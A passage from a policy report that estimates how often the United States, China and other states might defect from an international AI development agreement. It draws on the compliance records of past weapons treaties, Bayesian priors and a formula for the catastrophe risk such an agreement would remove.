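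Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China likes the idea of AI arms control because "Beijing intends to cheat". They expect American courts and agencies to make American companies obey, and the Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies do not. They add that China is behind in both models and chips, so it would gain from a treaty that slowed everyone else. They cite China's conduct under trade agreements, German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record.

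None of those examples is a Chinese arms control case, and the German one is evidence against the argument, because Germany began to cheat in the 1920s, when it was a democracy with independent courts. The idea that American institutions make the United States a reliable party is also only half right, because Washington has left great-power treaties almost as often as Moscow has broken them. Trade is an imperfect guide too, because a government can bend trade rules for years through subsidies and licences, and its partners lose money rather than security.

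China's own record on weapons treaties is better evidence, though there is little of it. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, a total of about 105 party-years. If the American account is right, China violated the biological convention for several years after joining. Counting that as one defection gives a rate of about 1% a year, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 5%. This probably understates the risk that China would defect, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires little of a country allowed to keep its nuclear weapons.

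That count leaves out some of China's other conduct. In the mid-1990s a state-owned company sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges, and Washington imposed no sanctions because it could not show that China's leadership had approved the sale. The count also leaves out the later reactor sales to Pakistan and the alleged nuclear test of 2020. This record shows a government that exploits loose rules and discloses little. It does not support the claim that China always cheats, and it cannot show what Beijing intends.

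Dodge and Hochberg's point about China being behind is harder to dismiss, but being behind can also discourage cheating. A country that trails has a reason to sign the agreement and to preserve it, because if others caught it cheating, the race would resume with the Americans still ahead. That restraint disappears if a secret project could overtake the Americans before anyone noticed, which depends on how many chips China could hide. About 190,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of its estimated stock at the end of 2025, would perform 10^26 FLOP in roughly six days. The United States has many more chips, so it could hide the same number by concealing a much smaller share of its stock.

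They also claim that nobody can verify limits on AI because inspectors can't count computing time, trained models or engineers. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They are clearly right about trained models, which fit on a portable drive. Their argument is weaker for chips, because they recommend strict export controls instead, covering hardware, cloud access and even chips already abroad, and enforcing these requires somebody to know where the chips are. Inspectors inside Chinese data centres would have a better chance of finding out than customs officers in Singapore. The best evidence for their claim is the large flow of smuggled chips, which shows how many can disappear when the country receiving them doesn't cooperate.

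The terms China seeks in negotiations would give some evidence of its intentions before anyone has to rely on them. A government that planned to cheat would probably push for an AI agreement with vague limits and national self-reporting, much as North Korea joined the biological weapons ban, which has no inspection system, and stayed out of the chemical weapons ban, which has one. If Beijing instead accepted a full register of its chips and foreign inspectors at its largest sites, planned deception should be less likely, though still possible, since Syria declared its chemical weapons to inspectors and kept some back.

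### Promises already made about AI

Governments and companies have begun to make promises about AI itself, and these are closer in subject to an AI agreement than any weapons treaty is. In 2023 leading American companies promised the White House that they would test their models, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment that found average compliance of 53%. Companies scored lowest, an average of 17%, on protecting the files that contain a trained model. The scores were based on what companies had made public, so a company that kept its security measures secret would look worse than it was.

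The 53% score is more useful as a warning about leakage than as evidence of a 47% defection rate. It suggests that a government which promised restraint on behalf of its companies would have to check them. It is a poor measure of defection because the pledges had no deadline, inspectors or penalty, and many of the shortfalls look like the unfiled reports and late paperwork of the arms treaties. The pledges also came from companies rather than governments, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with laxer rules.

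Anthropic's policy is a clearer example of a promise failing under competition. From 2023, the company said it would pause if its safeguards were not good enough for the models it was building. The version of the policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was lawful and public, so it resembles withdrawal more than cheating. A company that stops alone loses ground, and an agreement between rivals is meant to remove that pressure by letting each party expect the others to stop too. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic, or a government, would have kept a promise that also bound its competitors.

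On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six American technology companies, including Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Ten weeks later, it has no meaningful compliance record.

There are even fewer AI agreements between governments to count. The declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 are not binding. In late September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements, the Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese called them an "AI Dialogue". Both described the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

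Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken for the American side of the talks. In November he said the two countries also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Later that month Trump met Xi Jinping in China. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Around the same time, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle AI.

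As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has promised the other to limit its training of AI models, so neither has had such a promise to break. The incident channel could produce the first real evidence of how they keep AI commitments. If an American or Chinese AI system causes serious harm abroad, others will be able to see whether its government used the channel, how quickly, and whether its report was true.

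## From the record to a prior, and from the prior to risk removed

After choosing which past agreements to use for comparison, an estimator still has to turn the counts from those agreements into a probability of defection, then work out how much risk an AI agreement removes at that probability.

### The counts side by side

The table shows the known defections from each group of agreements, excluding technical violations and unresolved compliance concerns. The great powers signed many treaties with each other, so in their row the unit is one country's membership of one treaty.

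| Agreements | Outside checks | Defectors among all parties | Defectors among capable parties | Defections per party-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspectors | 5 of 185 (2.7%) | 5 of 15–25, an assumed number (20–33%) | 0.05–0.06% |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | 4 of 189 (2.1%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0.04–0.05% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors | 3 of 193 (1.6%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.05–0.06% |
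| Nuclear Suppliers Group | None | 2 of 48 (4%) | No usable list | 0.08–0.17% |
| Great-power treaties, American and Soviet or Russian memberships | Mixed | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 2.0% |

The suppliers' row is the least certain. Both of its defections are disputed, and the annual rate assumes that membership averaged between half and all of today's 48 over fifty years. The nuclear count also depends on which list the estimator uses. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* cites a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center that counts seven non-nuclear parties as having pursued weapons, because it adds South Korea and Yugoslavia. That would raise the share from 2.7% to 3.8%.

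The annual rates differ by a factor of up to fifty, but the shares of capable parties that defected are all between 20% and 44%. A prior for Washington or Beijing should therefore start from those shares, even though they cover different periods (29 years for the chemical convention, 56 for the nuclear treaty).

The record also allows a rough split by strength of verification:

| Agreements | Party-years with stronger checks | Party-years with weaker checks or none |
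|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0 or 1 defection in about 2,250, under an Additional Protocol (0–0.04% a year) | 5 in 5,600–8,200 (0.06–0.09%) |
| Chemical and biological | 3 in 5,100–5,700, chemical (0.05–0.06%) | 4 in 7,300–9,800, biological (0.04–0.05%) |
| Great-power | 2 in about 144, while inspections or observation flights continued (1.4%) | 4 in about 163 (2.5%) |

The figure of 2,250 is based on the assumption that the number of states under an Additional Protocol grew steadily from none in 1997 to 132 in 2021 and then stayed there. The "0 or 1" depends on how Iran's undeclared activities after 2015 are counted. In the great-power row, the two defections under stronger checks are Russia's suspension of the conventional forces treaty and the US withdrawal from Open Skies.

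Two of the three rows show lower defection rates under stronger verification, but the evidence in both is weak. If the Additional Protocol made no difference, there would still be a 13% to 25% chance of no defections in 2,250 party-years at the weaker-check rate. If inspections made no difference between the great powers, there would be about a 40% chance that two or fewer of the six defections fell in the inspected years. Most of the inspected years also came between 1988 and 2007, when relations were unusually good. An estimator can reasonably lower the defection rate a little for strong verification, but most of verification's value lies in catching a cheat in time, which enters the calculation separately.

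### Turning counts into a prior

The smallest relevant record covers the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, one of which, the Soviet Union, cheated. Even if each sponsor had only a 10% chance of cheating, at least one of the three would cheat 27% of the time.

The Beta-binomial rule is a standard way to combine a small count with prior uncertainty. Let p be the unknown chance that a capable party defects during the life of an agreement. Before looking at any cases, the estimator describes how plausible each value of p is with a Beta curve. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape, and its height at p is proportional to

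p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

Its mean is a / (a + b). Now suppose that k of n parties defected. For a given p, the chance of that result is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule says to multiply the old curve by this chance. The exponents add, so the result is another Beta curve, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. In practice the estimator adds the defectors to a and the compliers to b. The chance that the next similar party defects is the new mean:

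(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A common neutral starting point is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which carries about as much weight as half a defector and half a complier. Adding the sponsors' one defector and two compliers gives Beta(1.5, 2.5), with a mean of 1.5 / 4, or 37.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 82%, so three cases rule out only extreme values. Reclassifying one case would move the mean by 25 points, to 12.5% if the Soviet Union had complied or to 62.5% if a second sponsor had cheated. The starting point matters much less, since Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of p as equally likely, would give a mean of 40%.

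Adding other cases narrows the interval. The nuclear, biological and chemical treaties together had about 43 capable parties, if 20 is taken as the middle of the assumed nuclear range, and 12 of them defected. Excluding the three sponsors leaves 11 defectors among 40 parties. The estimator can count each party as a full case, or as a fraction of one if it resembles the AI case less closely.

| Cases used | Beta curve | Mean | 95% interval |
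|---|---|---|---|
| The three sponsors | Beta(1.5, 2.5) | 37.5% | 4–82% |
| Sponsors, plus 40 other capable parties at a quarter weight | Beta(4.25, 9.75) | 30% | 10–56% |
| Sponsors, plus the 40 at full weight | Beta(12.5, 31.5) | 28% | 16–42% |
| All 567 memberships of the three treaties | Beta(12.5, 555.5) | 2.2% | 1.2–3.5% |

The last row has the narrowest interval but is the least useful. Its range doesn't overlap with the one above it, because most of the 567 memberships belong to governments that never wanted the banned weapon. A Beta interval accounts for chance variation but not for an unrepresentative sample. The third row's interval is also too narrow, because the table treats the 12 defections as independent when seven governments committed them all, with Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Russia each appearing twice. The quarter weight in the second row is a judgement, but 10–56%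 seems a fair range to draw from the capable parties' record over the life of a treaty.

A similar rule for annual rates adds half an event to the count and divides by the party-years. Six great-power defections in 306 party-years give 6.5 / 306, or 2.1% a year, with an interval from 0.8% to 4.0%. At that rate, each party has a 19% chance of defecting at least once over ten years, with an interval from 8% to 34%.

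### A range for each kind of failure

The ranges below are the report's own estimates for the first ten years of an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. They are based on the record of past compliance, adjusted for undiscovered cheating and because this agreement would demand more than most.

| Kind of failure | Range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Technical violation, any given party | 50–90% | 75% |
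| Secret defection, the United States or China, each | 5–20% | 10% |
| Open exit or repudiation, the United States or China, each | 10–30% | 15% |
| Defection by another capable member, each | 3–15% | 7% |
| Leakage, as a share of the world's AI computing power that one government could gather | 0.1–3% | 1% |

The range for technical violations is based on late reports and missed destruction deadlines, and it matters little for risk. For secret defection, Moscow's two covert breaches (the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile) in 306 American and Russian party-years give 6% over ten years. If half of all cheating stays hidden, the annual rate doubles and the ten-year figure is about 12%. The range extends to 20% because a secret AI project might offer a larger advantage than a radar or a missile. For open exit, four cases in the same party-years give 12%, and the American rate since 2000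 gives 30%. The range for other members comes from the shares of capable parties that defected, converted into annual rates and widened slightly in both directions.

Some leakage is almost certain, so the question is how much. The top of the range is Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled to China, about 3% of the world's stock. The bottom comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. *Plan A*, its proposal for a US–China deal, assumes that Chinese officials might begin diverting chips a year before the deal starts. According to a passage that a reader quotes beneath the proposal, they could gather between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US government unambiguous evidence, assuming competent American enforcement. At the end of 2025, that share would have been about 23,000 to 320,000 H100-equivalents,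 enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in between four days and seven weeks if the chips worked together perfectly.

One theoretical argument implies that all of these ranges are too low. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. If that model were right, the chance of defection would be close to 100%.

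The great-power treaties count against the single-round game as a general account of rivals, since they lasted 19 years on average. Rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other have something to lose by cheating. The single-round game becomes more realistic when one side thinks the contest is nearly over. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models a repeated game in which each state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret until somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Verification deters cheating less as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish it. An agreement signed late would therefore belong near the top of the ranges.

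### When several parties could defect

The formula that turned an annual rate into a chance over decades also works across parties. If each of n parties defects independently with chance p, the chance that at least one defects is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 10%, this is 19% for two parties, 41% for five and 65% for ten.

Under the central estimates, the United States and China each have a 10% chance of cheating in secret and a 15% chance of leaving openly. By the same formula, each country's chance of complying for ten years is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, and the chance that at least one of them defects is 1 − 0.765², or 41%. The low ends of the ranges give 27% and the high ends give 69%.

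These figures treat the two governments' decisions as independent, but each would depend on the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A government that starts to doubt its rival has a reason to cheat first. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warns that weak verification therefore tempts states to pre-empt each other, as well as failing to deter cheating. In RAND's model, restraint can fail even if both sides want it, when one doubts that the other will make its own AI industry visible enough to check. A government also cannot prove its compliance if it cannot see what its own companies are doing.

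Both governments could also respond to the same event. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, one commenter asks what would happen if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments knew it. Each could then run such a system in secret on modest hardware. Neither would need evidence that the other was cheating, because each would know that the other could.

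To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a decade has an 80% chance of being calm, in which case each party has a 2.5% chance of defecting, and a 20% chance of being tense, in which case each has a 40% chance. Each party's overall chance of defecting is still 10%.

| Five parties, 10% each on average | Independent | Same calm or tense decade for all |
|---|---|---|
| At least one defects | 41% | 28% |
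| At least three defect | 0.9% | 6.4% |

When decisions to defect are linked, a single defection is less likely but a general collapse is about seven times as likely. For superintelligence, the chance of a single defection (the first row) matters more because one successful defector may be enough, so assuming independence overstates the risk. If the agreement could survive one defection but not several, the same assumption would greatly understate the risk.

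Uncertainty about p has a similar effect even if the governments' decisions are not linked. With the Beta(1.5, 2.5) curve from the three sponsors, each party has a 37.5% chance of defecting. If p were known to be exactly 37.5%, at least one of two parties would defect 61% of the time and both would defect 14% of the time. Under the curve, these chances are 56% and 19%, because if p is high, it is high for both parties.

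Some links have the opposite effect. RAND notes that a state is partly deterred from causing a catastrophe if it expects to be harmed too, though this does not restrain a government that mainly wants to reach AGI first. A frightening accident could persuade both governments at once to keep the agreement.

### How much risk is left

The amount of risk an agreement removes depends on five quantities, all measured over the same period:

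- P0 is the chance of catastrophe with no agreement.
- Pc is the chance if all parties comply.
- Pd is the chance after a successful defection.
- q is the chance that some party defects.
- s is the chance that others stop a defection in time, given that it happens.

With an agreement, there are three possibilities. Everyone complies, with chance 1 − q, and the risk is Pc. Somebody defects and others stop it, with chance q × s, and the risk is again Pc. Somebody defects and succeeds, with chance q(1 − s), and the risk is Pd. Averaging the three gives Pc + q(1 − s)(Pd − Pc). The risk removed is P0 minus that average:

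risk removed = (P0 − Pc) − q(1 − s)(Pd − Pc)

The first bracket is what the agreement would achieve with perfect compliance, and the rest is what defection takes away.

A P0 of 10% is a convenient round figure, and Scher and colleagues write that many experts think there is around a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed humans at all tasks. Suppose that Pd is also 10%, so that a successful defection returns the risk to what it would have been without an agreement. Suppose also that Pc is 2%, because some risk remains under full compliance from countries outside the agreement, leakage and mistakes in permitted work. Full compliance would then reduce the risk by 8 percentage points.

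| Chance of defection (q) | Chance of stopping it in time (s) | Chance of a successful defection, q(1 − s) | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 6.8 points |
| 60% | 20% | 48% | 4.2 points |

The second agreement is twice as likely to suffer a defection and much worse at stopping one, but it still removes more than half the risk that perfect compliance would. When Pd equals P0, the formula reduces to (P0 − Pc) × (1 − q(1 − s)), so the share of its benefit that an agreement keeps equals its chance of avoiding a successful defection.

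Leakage that no government chose raises Pc. If smuggled chips raised Pc from 2% to 3%, the first agreement would remove 5.95 percentage points of risk instead of 6.8.

### Estimating the chance of stopping a cheat

The value of s is harder to estimate than q because others must both detect the defection early enough and respond effectively. If each has a 70% chance, s is 49%. If detection has a 50% chance and an effective response 40%, s is 20%. Many technical proposals deal only with detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats detection as the endpoint and does not specify what response would deter a violation. It also warns that its figure for a detectable site, 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a single analysis of open research. That analysis shows that detection is possible at that size but does not show how small a site others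 could find.

Averaging across monitoring methods would also overstate the chance of detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at the system's weakest point, because a rational cheat will choose that point. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres, 80% of chip diversions but only 30% of runs disguised as ordinary use, the relevant figure is 30%, not the 68% average. This assumes that the cheat knows the weak point and is able to use it. A party may also cheat only when it expects to get away with it, so s should usually be lower than the share of random violations that monitors would catch.

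Detection can also weaken over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the chance that states secretly build nuclear weapons with the help of AI. It multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance of escaping detection and sums over ten years, which is a continuous version of q(1 − s). The chance of detection falls as the technology for hiding a programme gets ahead of the technology for finding one. When AI is transformative, detection is imperfect in the middle years even under the setting most favourable to the detectors. The ranking of the scenarios holds when the model's six parameters change one at a time, but it may not hold when several change together. An agreement also can't simply add monitoring until s is high enough, because of the trade-off with secrecy that Mark Daley describes in War on the Rocks.

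The developers of Plan A are more hopeful. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about the plan, around 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. That supports a fairly high s against hidden clusters as long as the open projects continue, which they would not under an indefinite halt.

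This report estimates s at 20% to 50% for the United States and China. It would be higher for a small member that depends on foreign chips. The same range seems reasonable for both kinds of defection, because an open exit is easy to detect but the response would still have to work against a nuclear power. With s in this range, q between 27% and 69%, and the other quantities as above, an agreement would remove between 3.6 and 6.9 points of risk. The central values, 41% for q and 35% for s, give 5.9 points.

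### When a broken agreement is worse than none

This all assumes that Pd is no higher than P0. Pd could be higher if the agreement changes who builds dangerous AI, or how fast. A secret project has no outside critics and may skip safety work to finish before anyone notices. The parties that comply may also be the more careful ones, in which case the first superintelligence would come from a less careful government than it would have without the agreement.

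Stockpiled computing power is a further danger. Plan A would let data centres keep growing while restricting the research done in them. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this adding "dry tinder", because if the rules broke down, somebody could quickly redirect the computing power to the banned research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing power makes the runaway phase of AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the relationship also holds in the other direction, and an agreement collapsed after computing power had grown tenfold, a transition that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two months.

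The table keeps P0 at 10% and Pc at 2% and varies only Pd.

| Risk after a successful defection (Pd) | Risk removed at q = 30%, s = 50% | Risk removed at q = 60%, s = 20% | Chance of successful defection at which the agreement stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 7.4 points | 6.1 points | Never |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4.2 | 100% |
| 15% | 6.1 | 1.8 | 62% |
| 20% | 5.3 | −0.6 | 44% |
| 30% | 3.8 | −5.4 | 29% |

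The last column comes from setting the risk removed to zero, which gives q(1 − s) = (P0 − Pc) / (Pd − Pc). An agreement with good enforcement still reduces risk in every row. One with poor enforcement starts to increase risk at a Pd somewhere between 15% and 20%, so an estimator who expects frequent defection should worry most about what would happen in a collapse.

A designer can lower Pd in advance. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends growing computing power in a coordinated world, but calls for measures that would make that power easier to limit if the deal broke down. An agreement could instead slow AI mainly by limiting chips, which would leave less computing power to redirect. The draft by Scher and colleagues falls between the two, since it keeps data centres running but would strip a departing party of its large clusters.

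### What delay is worth

Even a successful defection may come years after the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and safety researchers could use that time. If each year of delay cuts the remaining risk by 5%, a defection after ten years of restraint would leave a risk of 10% × 0.95^10, or 6.0%. With q at 60% and s at 20%, the agreement would remove 6.1 percentage points of risk, instead of the 4.2 calculated without counting the delay.

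Shorter delays remove much less risk. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause alone might gain around six months, compared with the couple of years they expect from a US–China halt that nobody enforces elsewhere. On the same assumption, the poorly enforced agreement would remove 4.6 points of risk if a defection came after two years, and 4.3 if it came after six months.

The 5% is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero if safety research needs access to the very systems that the agreement bans. Growing stocks of chips could also cancel the gain, since each year of delay would add to what a defector could seize. The formula measures only whether a catastrophe happens, so it leaves out the value of the ten years that people would have lived in the meantime.

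### Can so few cases support a prior?

An interval from 4% to 82% tells us little about q, but the risk removed varies much less than q does. With P0 and Pd at 10%, Pc at 2% and s at 50%, the agreement removes 7.8 percentage points of risk if q is 4% and 4.7 if q is 82%. Moving from the low end of the interval to the high end therefore cuts the benefit by 40%. Doubling P0 and Pd to 20%, which is well within the range of expert opinion, more than doubles the benefit.

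People who refuse to estimate a prior still assume one. Someone who dismisses an agreement on the grounds that states always cheat assumes a q near 100%, and someone who takes signatures at face value assumes a q of zero. Both values are outside even the widest interval. Evidence about a particular government can also change the estimate quickly. Starting from the 10% central estimate for secret defection, suppose that a government planning to cheat would be a quarter as likely as an honest one to accept a full register of its chips and foreign inspectors at its largest sites. If the government accepts, the estimate falls to about 2.7%.

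The sceptic's case is stronger when a collapse would be dangerous. With Pd at 20% and s at 20%, the agreement stops helping when q passes 56%, which lies within the range of 27% to 69%. In this case, we can't tell from the record whether the agreement would reduce risk at all. The AI Futures Project says it has not studied seriously enough the base rate at which such deals decay, or how Plan A differs from past agreements.

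### Does one defector cancel everything?

Unless successful defection is certain, restraint removes some risk in the cases where nobody succeeds in defecting. Opponents of an agreement sometimes argue that superintelligence needs only one builder, so a single cheat makes everyone else's restraint pointless. This is true of a defection that succeeds and leaves the risk at P0 or above. The formula gives zero benefit when q(1 − s), the chance of successful defection, is 100% and Pd equals P0.

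The number of capable parties is a better reason for concern. The formula for risk removed has a single q and s, which works well enough for two parties. With more, several may defect and others must stop all of them. If each party defects with chance p and others stop each attempt independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p(1 − s))^n. Taking the 23.5% central estimate for a great power as p, and s at 50%:

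| Capable parties | At least one defects | At least one succeeds | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 22% | 6.2 points |
| 5 | 74% | 46% | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 93% | 71% | 2.3 points |

Even with ten parties as unreliable as the great powers, the agreement would keep over a quarter of its full benefit. The table probably overstates the risk from smaller countries, whose chance of defecting is nearer 7% and whom others could stop more easily by cutting off their chip supply. But cheaper training would add capable parties over time and make each secret project harder to find, so an agreement could move from the first row towards the last even if no government became less honest.
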